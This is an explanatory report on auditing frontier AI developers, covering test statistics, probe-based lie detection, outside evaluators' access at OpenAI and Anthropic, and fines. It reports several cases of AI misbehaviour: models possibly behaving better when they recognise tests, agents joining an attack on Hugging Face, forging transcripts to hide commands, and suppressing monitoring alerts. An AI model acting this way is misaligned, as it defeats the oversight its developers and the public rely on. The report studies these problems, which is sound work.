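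If all n tasks come back clean, the same formula gives an upper limit on the rate. The auditor solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the rate r at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. For large n, r is very close to 3/n, so after 1,000 clean tasks the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%.

If Heron's staff give the assistant 200,000 tasks a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 600 incidents a month. To show that incidents happen less than once a month, the auditor would need about 600,000 clean tasks. This might be affordable for short questions, but not for tasks that each take an agent several hours. Tests of this kind are good at finding common problems but can't easily rule out rare ones, which would include the catastrophes that concern lawmakers.

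### When the tests are not independent

These figures assume that each test is an independent draw from the situations the model meets in real use. That assumption fails if the model can recognise tests. Suppose Heron's assistant switches off its monitoring in 1 of every 100 real tasks but never when it recognises a test. The auditor runs all 1,000 tasks in the same simulated office, and there is a 50% chance that something about the office lets the assistant recognise the test. If it does, the auditor will see no failures. The formula gives a chance of about 1 in 23,000 of seeing no failures, but the true chance is at least one half, and running another 10,000 tasks in the same office would not bring it below that.

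According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have shown low rates of deception partly because it recognised it was being tested. An auditor can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, if the company shares it. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached an answer.

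An auditor can partly avoid the problem by examining logs of real use. If the auditor draws a random sample of tasks that Heron's staff gave the assistant last month, the assistant can't have recognised them as tests. But the sample shows only situations that have already come up, and a model that can switch off its monitoring may leave gaps in the logs.

A company can also break the assumption by selecting the evidence. Suppose the assistant misbehaves in 4% of tasks, and Heron runs 10,000 tasks in 100 batches of 100. About 400 tasks will go wrong, but there is an 82% chance that at least one batch will be entirely clean. If Heron gives the auditor only a clean batch, every record in it will be genuine, yet the auditor will conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%.

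Selective reporting can be less deliberate than this. Charnock and colleagues mention that some developers report results only with the safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past them. An auditor can avoid most of these problems by choosing the test questions, running the tests and keeping access to the same version of the model so that others can repeat the tests later. Otherwise, the auditor needs to know about every test the company ran. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Most evaluators get less than that, but METR still had to take OpenAI's word for it.

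### Can more data make up for less access?

Most debate about auditors' powers concerns how much of the model they should see. Goyal and colleagues tested whether other resources could replace access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries it received, and how large it was, with size representing the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

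| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size, in parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and larger probes |
| Detect a manipulated response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | More access |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

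The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues used artificial data to train classifiers with a wide range of gaps. They trained the probes on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested the probes on 253 others. Among medium and large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

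This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is a difference in the model's outputs. Knowing how the model reached each decision would add little. An auditor who estimated the gap by counting the bank's approvals would typically be off by about 10 percentage points after 50 queries per group, and by about 1 point after 5,000.

In the second task, a dishonest developer passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and the probe has to distinguish genuine responses from manipulated ones. Goyal and colleagues measured the probability that the probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction improved the results by 0.08 on average. The internal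 layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

With these gains, the average is about 0.69, which is far from reliable, although it includes probes with very few queries. Adding queries helped up to about 100 per model, but rarely beyond that. The developer in this experiment handed over genuine activations from the wrong input. A more determined company might forge the activations. Goyal and colleagues think that would be harder than changing a single output, but they did not test it.

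The third task used real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took about 5,000 transcripts per model from an existing collection called Liars' Bench. In each one, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model followed an instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

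The average scores of the largest probes across the four models were as follows.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and six internal layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

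The first internal layer made a large difference, and the other five added little. Making the probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

More transcripts could sometimes make up for less access. Probes given only text needed 1,800 transcripts to reach a score of 0.85, while probes also given probabilities needed about 560. If a company refuses to share probabilities, an auditor could therefore ask for about three times as many transcripts. But more transcripts could not fully replace access to an internal layer. On average, probes did slightly worse with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layer than with 100 transcripts and an internal layer. The exception was Mistral, where probes did about as well with 1,000 transcripts and probabilities as with 100 transcripts and an internal layer. An access rule based on tests of one model might be wrong for another.

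Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. This seems right, because for a fairness audit, a law that guaranteed access to activations but let the company limit the auditor to 50 queries could be worse than one that guaranteed unlimited queries but access only to outputs.

### Why a trained probe is not an auditor

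The probes' high scores for lie detection depended on the type of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on types of lies they had not been trained to detect, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Two of the new types are very important for safety audits. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a question about biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In the other, the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. On this second type, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

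An auditor checking a model for dangerous knowledge would most want to catch these lies. Training on more transcripts made the probes slightly worse at catching them on average, and in some cases more access did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to detect signs of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. A real auditor faces the same difficulty, because nobody can supply labelled examples of an undiscovered type of deception.

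The experiments also leave out much of what auditors do, such as reading documents, interviewing people and choosing the next question based on earlier answers. The probes were trained on hundreds of models with known fairness gaps, while an auditor of a frontier developer may have one model and no known results to train on. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower limit on what each kind of access allows.

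"Computing power" in these experiments means the size of the probe, and even the largest probe was tiny. An audit of a frontier model would use most of its computing power to run the model through long tasks thousands of times, so the finding that larger probes helped little does not justify giving auditors a small computing budget. On the lie detection task, a simple statistical method did about as well as the neural networks, so there may have been little room for a larger probe to improve the results.

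Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data either. The best evidence on such access comes from an "auditing game" that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in 2025, in which teams with different access looked for a language model's hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues summarize it, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

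The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more, and the teams may have differed in skill. But the game was closer to a real audit than the lie detection task in one important way, because the teams had to discover what the model was trying to do, while a probe in the lie detection task was trained on thousands of labelled examples of what to find. Access probably helps more in an open search, where the training data can suggest what to look for, and may help only a little when auditors already know. Goyal and colleagues cite a separate comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals slightly outperformed those that used only its text.

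### What no audit can establish yet

Even an auditor with full access can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If Heron's model never designs a working pathogen in testing, it may be unable to, or the testers may not have found the right approach. Better prompts can change the result, as can software that gives the model tools and breaks its work into steps. Users will have years to try combinations of these that the auditor had no time to test. An auditor can estimate the worst a model could do more reliably by training it further, but the estimate still depends on the auditor's skill and choice of training material.

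In principle, someone who thoroughly understood a model's internal calculations could show that nothing in them would produce a certain behaviour. Casper and colleagues thought that this could eventually support much stronger assurances than testing, but as of 2024 researchers had explained only networks doing simple tasks this thoroughly. Lie detectors that read a model's activations do poorly on unfamiliar lies, which suggests that researchers can read large models' activations but are still far from understanding them.

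Auditors also can't yet rule out that a company is deceiving them, for instance by giving them different weights from the ones its staff use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the two highest of their AI Assurance Levels were not yet feasible.

An auditor who finds nothing should therefore describe the search as well as the result. For Heron's model, the auditor might report that four biologists and two engineers spent 20 working days with a version trained never to refuse, could retrain it as they liked, and did not get a workable plan for a pathogen from it. Readers could then judge whether a well-funded group with a year to work might do better.

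## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators who worked inside frontier developers in 2026 did so under voluntary contracts that set who could come, how long they could stay, what they could access and what they could make public. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worked under several such contracts. The terms differed so much that the public can be far better able to check the findings of one METR report than those of another.

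For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Later in the year, evaluators spent time inside the companies and negotiated over what they could see and publish.

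### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let three researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them back on August 5, after they asked how it had put the data together. It invited them again on August 15 to give them a fuller set of transcripts, after they pointed out that the earlier set was incomplete. The three visits totaled six days, and METR published the report on August 26.

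The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much to read in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false, because the attacking agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR estimates that they succeeded in doing this at least once in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. An auditor who relies on a developer's logs therefore has to consider tampering by the model as well as by the company.

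METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, including how the agents worked together and why they joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. OpenAI also set the period covered, June 26 to July 13. This excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not put it back in a similar situation to see what would have changed its behaviour.

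The investigation established much of what the agents did, but the public could not learn from it whether OpenAI had fixed the cause. METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned countermeasures would work. It acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

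OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's public report. METR was allowed to describe the scope and terms of its work, and it stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. One noted exception was that METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. Readers can tell which excerpts are paraphrased, but they can't check whether the paraphrases are accurate.

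OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, the researchers stand by their substantive claims but write that they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It was honest of them to admit this. A better redaction clause would not have removed the pressure on their judgement, because METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to come back. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted it to allow the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

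In a separate review at OpenAI that summer, outside evaluators had deep access but weaker publication rights. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors the company's agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and could not take their OpenAI-issued devices off the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own.

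### The argument over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5, according to two people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters.

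The companies worried that an evaluator who worked inside one of them could carry secrets to another. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A ban would protect secrets, but there are few qualified evaluators, and one who had seen two companies' safeguards could notice what one of them lacked.

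Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods, reached their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system had stricter terms.

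The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose a new training method makes a model much better at hacking. The company may want to keep competitors from learning how the method works, but readers worried about cyberattacks want to know how much difference it made. If the company removes the whole passage, readers can't tell whether it was protecting the method or hiding the result. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In the September letter, more than 200 researchers accordingly asked for protection from retaliation as well as control over findings.

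### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It is also encouraging staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though Anthropic chose METR and banks can't choose their examiners.

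METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. For example, METR might write that Anthropic cut two pages about an incident because they described the model's architecture, but that METR thought only one paragraph described it. None of the published terms gives an outsider the power to settle such a dispute.

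Reports differ on how far the exceptions go. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as things Anthropic can redact. A fuller Reuters story, which CNA also carried, describes all three as off limits to METR. The difference matters because an evaluator who has read the material can take it into account even if the report can't mention it, while one who hasn't may not know that a conclusion is wrong.

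METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

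A company can reasonably check whether a new evaluator keeps secrets before sharing more of them. But because Anthropic will decide after the current review whether to give SecureBio more access, SecureBio has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic in that review. A fixed rule, such as automatically expanding access after one review without a leak, would protect Anthropic equally well without creating that incentive.

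METR published its own proposals the day before Anthropic's announcement. They included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope and limits of its work.

### OpenAI's four agreements

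OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, the day California sued it. Each has a different job. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked like contract work for OpenAI, and Goodfire's role does seem closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

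METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. METR can test saved versions of the model and search the training and monitoring records. The two have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

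Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. It will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Demanding tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

A single clear case could disprove the claim about internal use. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, so Apollo's finding may depend on which models and dates it examines. Apollo could confirm the claim about tests by finding nothing, but that would be weaker evidence of how the models behave when nobody is testing them.

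OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, from Apollo's two public reports, but it can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

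Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's log and publish what it found. If the log were missing, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not publish the account itself.

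Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, and it would be unfair to publish a rumour as a finding. An attestation also makes the company responsible for the statement, which SB 53's ban on false statements may cover. But some of the most important facts about a company leave no record, such as a manager telling an engineer not to put a concern in writing, and OpenAI decides whether the public hears about those. Asking for an attestation may also reveal that someone has talked. If only four people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could narrow the source down to them.

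### Whom evaluators can talk to

OpenAI's employees had a recent reason to worry about being identified. Around the beginning of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood team that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI actually fired him for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he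 denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It did not publish evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires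 Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the company had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

Outsiders can't determine who is right from these statements. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly against people it found troublesome. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later. The effect on other employees is harder to undo. Even if the dismissals were fair, engineers who saw two colleagues lose their jobs after contact with evaluators will probably be careful about what they tell evaluators in future. SB 53 protects certain employees who take warnings to the authorities, a group that doesn't include METR or Apollo.

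The November agreements did little to reassure critics. In September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". But under the agreement with Apollo, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint might well not be on the approved list.

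Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said that OpenAI was providing deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

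Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The critics seem right that the agreements fall short of it, since Apollo often needs the company's permission to ask questions that an employee could ask a colleague freely. OpenAI may still be right that it is sensible to start with a limited phase.

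The table below compares outside evaluators' access under the main arrangements, including METR's review of the pace of AI development at Anthropic, which METR published in November.

| Arrangement | People and time | What evaluators could see | Main limits | Who set the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | 3 people, 6 days | Agents' messages, about 1,300 transcripts | Could not query the main model | Both sides agreed seven in advance |
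| Review of monitoring, OpenAI | 2 people, 3 weeks | Code, documents, some technical staff | Escort on site; devices stayed there | The review covered one system |
| Review of pace, Anthropic | METR team, 11 weeks | Unreleased models' scores, computing data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic withheld a few items; interviews excluded some topics | METR studied a few set questions about acceleration |
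| METR embedded at Anthropic | 6 people, announced in October | Systems similar to those of risk assessment staff | Reports differ on whether some areas are closed | METR chooses its own conclusions and what to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, some code and training data, monitoring records | Approved staff; no Slack | Four claims in the agreement |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run in the first phase | Saved versions of the model, training and monitoring records | No Slack | METR, within that run |

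The right to publish did not always increase with access.

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | What evaluators can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Any non-public information | Whether important information is missing |
| Review of monitoring, OpenAI | Sensitive information, from a broad summary | They cannot disclose redactions independently |
| Review of pace, Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether conclusions depend on redacted evidence |
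| METR embedded at Anthropic | Narrow categories only | METR can publicly question a redaction |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The report needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic may expand its rights later |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence | How redactions, or a refusal to attest, affect the conclusions |

### What METR found at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

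METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about 23 months (18 to 34 months given the interval).

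METR was more cautious overall. It thought the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

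METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI use. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers rather than working on its own. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. For example, if half the time needed to develop a model goes to training runs that AI can't shorten, making everything else 12 times faster would make development only about 1.8 times as fast.

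Outsiders would have missed much of this. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when it released a model called Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included, three of which finished training between July and October. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

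That goes further than METR's review of Anthropic's risk report from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence. The evaluators had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but they did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out.

Anthropic had already published its own estimates. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. These figures are consistent with METR's central estimate of 1.9. The Opus figure was a minimum, and METR explained that its estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because METR's included newer unreleased models. The increase across the three figures does not show that Anthropic's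 research sped up between documents, since each drew on different data and METR's uncertainty range includes all three.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, carries a German version of METR's report, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says there that some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the secret.

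The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the estimate of 1.9 and its confidence interval. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have much less information for assessing METR's statement that it saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next 12 months. METR was unsure about this conclusion and had changed its mind several times as it received more data. It said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

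Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they were made because the information was commercially sensitive and because explaining exactly what was driving the speedup could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument about risk is plausible. If Anthropic has found a much more efficient way to train models, publishing it would help every competitor, including careless ones. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and the commercial motive would lead it to remove the same pages, so readers can't tell how much each motive mattered.

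McCandlish said that this project began well before Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The distinction matters because the October terms appear to allow far fewer redactions. Data on algorithms, staff numbers and computing power do not obviously count as customer data, privileged information or model architecture. If Anthropic applies those categories narrowly, METR's embedded team should be able to publish much of the kind of evidence missing from the November report. If Anthropic removes similar evidence again, METR can say publicly that the categories don't justify the removal.

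The two sides also have yet to agree on what the findings mean under Anthropic's own framework. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and McCandlish promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood. For now, Anthropic decides whether the speed an outsider measured triggers its own rules.

A developer can keep information from competitors and still show it to officials. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report. Lawmakers could then read the evidence METR relied on, and Anthropic could still keep its methods from other developers if Congress kept the report confidential.

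## Penalties and enforcement

Anthropic pays no fine for disagreeing with METR about whether it has crossed its own threshold. An outside finding changes what a company does only if acting on it is cheaper than ignoring it. The economist Gary Becker set out the general reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Applied to a safety rule, a company that cares only about money complies when

C < p × F + L

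Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that an authority detects and proves a violation, and F is the fine. L is the other losses the company expects from a violation, such as lawsuits and lost customers, each weighted by its probability.

An audit raises p, the probability that a violation is caught, while the law sets F, the fine. Deterrence depends on p times F, so it fails when the fine is trivial, however thorough the audit, or when a company expects not to be caught, however large the fine.

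### The maximum fines

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. The table below shows each maximum fine as a share of that figure.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion | Who can bring a case | What counts as one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | State attorney general | No counting rule |
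| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005%, then 0.015% | State attorney general | No counting rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | Same as New York | State attorney general | No counting rule |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $600 million | European Commission | Matters less, because the cap depends on turnover |
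| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | Under 0.0001% | State attorney general and some local prosecutors | Courts decide case by case |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The amounts for the three state AI laws are maximum fines, and Latham & Watkins notes that in Illinois the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

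How a court counts violations can affect the maximum penalty more than the limit for each violation does. Suppose Heron, the imaginary developer from the audit example, runs a model for 30 days without a safeguard it had promised in its framework. A court could treat this as one violation or as 30, one for each day. Counting each day separately raises the maximum penalty from $1 million to $30 million in California, and to $88 million in New York or Illinois, where each violation after the first can carry a penalty of up to $3 million.

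California courts have sometimes counted violations of the Unfair Competition Law broadly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the court accepted about 240,000 violations, many of them individual copies of brochures and other marketing material.

### A safeguard that costs a month

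Suppose Heron earns $20 billion a year. Its framework promises a safeguard that would delay its next model by a month, which would cost about $100 million, the revenue Heron expects from the model each month. The framework also promises a routine test that costs $200,000. Without an audit, the authorities have a 5% chance of proving that Heron skipped either one, and an audit raises that chance to 80%.

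| Maximum fine | Expected fine, no audit | Expected fine, with audit | Enough to make Heron run the test? | Enough to make Heron accept the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $800,000 | Only with an audit | No |
| $3 million | $150,000 | $2.4 million | Only with an audit | No |
| $600 million | $30 million | $480 million | Yes | Only with an audit |

With fines at the American level of $3 million, an audit would get Heron to run the test but not to delay the release, even if the auditor were certain to catch the violation. The fine needed to make Heron accept the delay is $100 million divided by the chance of detection, which is $2 billion without an audit and $125 million with one. A legislature that wants to keep fines moderate therefore has a good reason to require audits. The European maximum is high enough, but the Commission must consider how serious a violation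 was and how long it lasted, and may impose much less.

Companies don't make every decision this way. A safety team that can point to a legal duty may win an argument with the sales department whatever the size of the fine, and many managers would rather not break the law. But a high fine also gives a company that has already broken a rule more reason to hide the evidence from its auditor. Brundage and colleagues' lower assurance levels, which mostly rely on the company's good faith, would then be least reliable when the company faced the largest fines.

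### Losses beyond the fine

Under the state laws, nearly all of the pressure on Heron to accept the delay has to come from L. A court order could create that pressure directly by barring Heron from offering the model until the safeguard worked. Heron would then suffer the delay it had tried to avoid, along with the legal costs.

Losing access to a market could cost as much. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a quarter of the new model's revenue came from Europe, four months without European sales would cost Heron $100 million.

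Customers are a less dependable source of pressure. A bank's contract may let it leave a supplier that breaks the law, but changing suppliers is expensive, and few customers follow safety disclosures closely. An audit could make a violation harder to overlook. According to Latham & Watkins, an Illinois developer will have 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a redacted copy to the attorney general.

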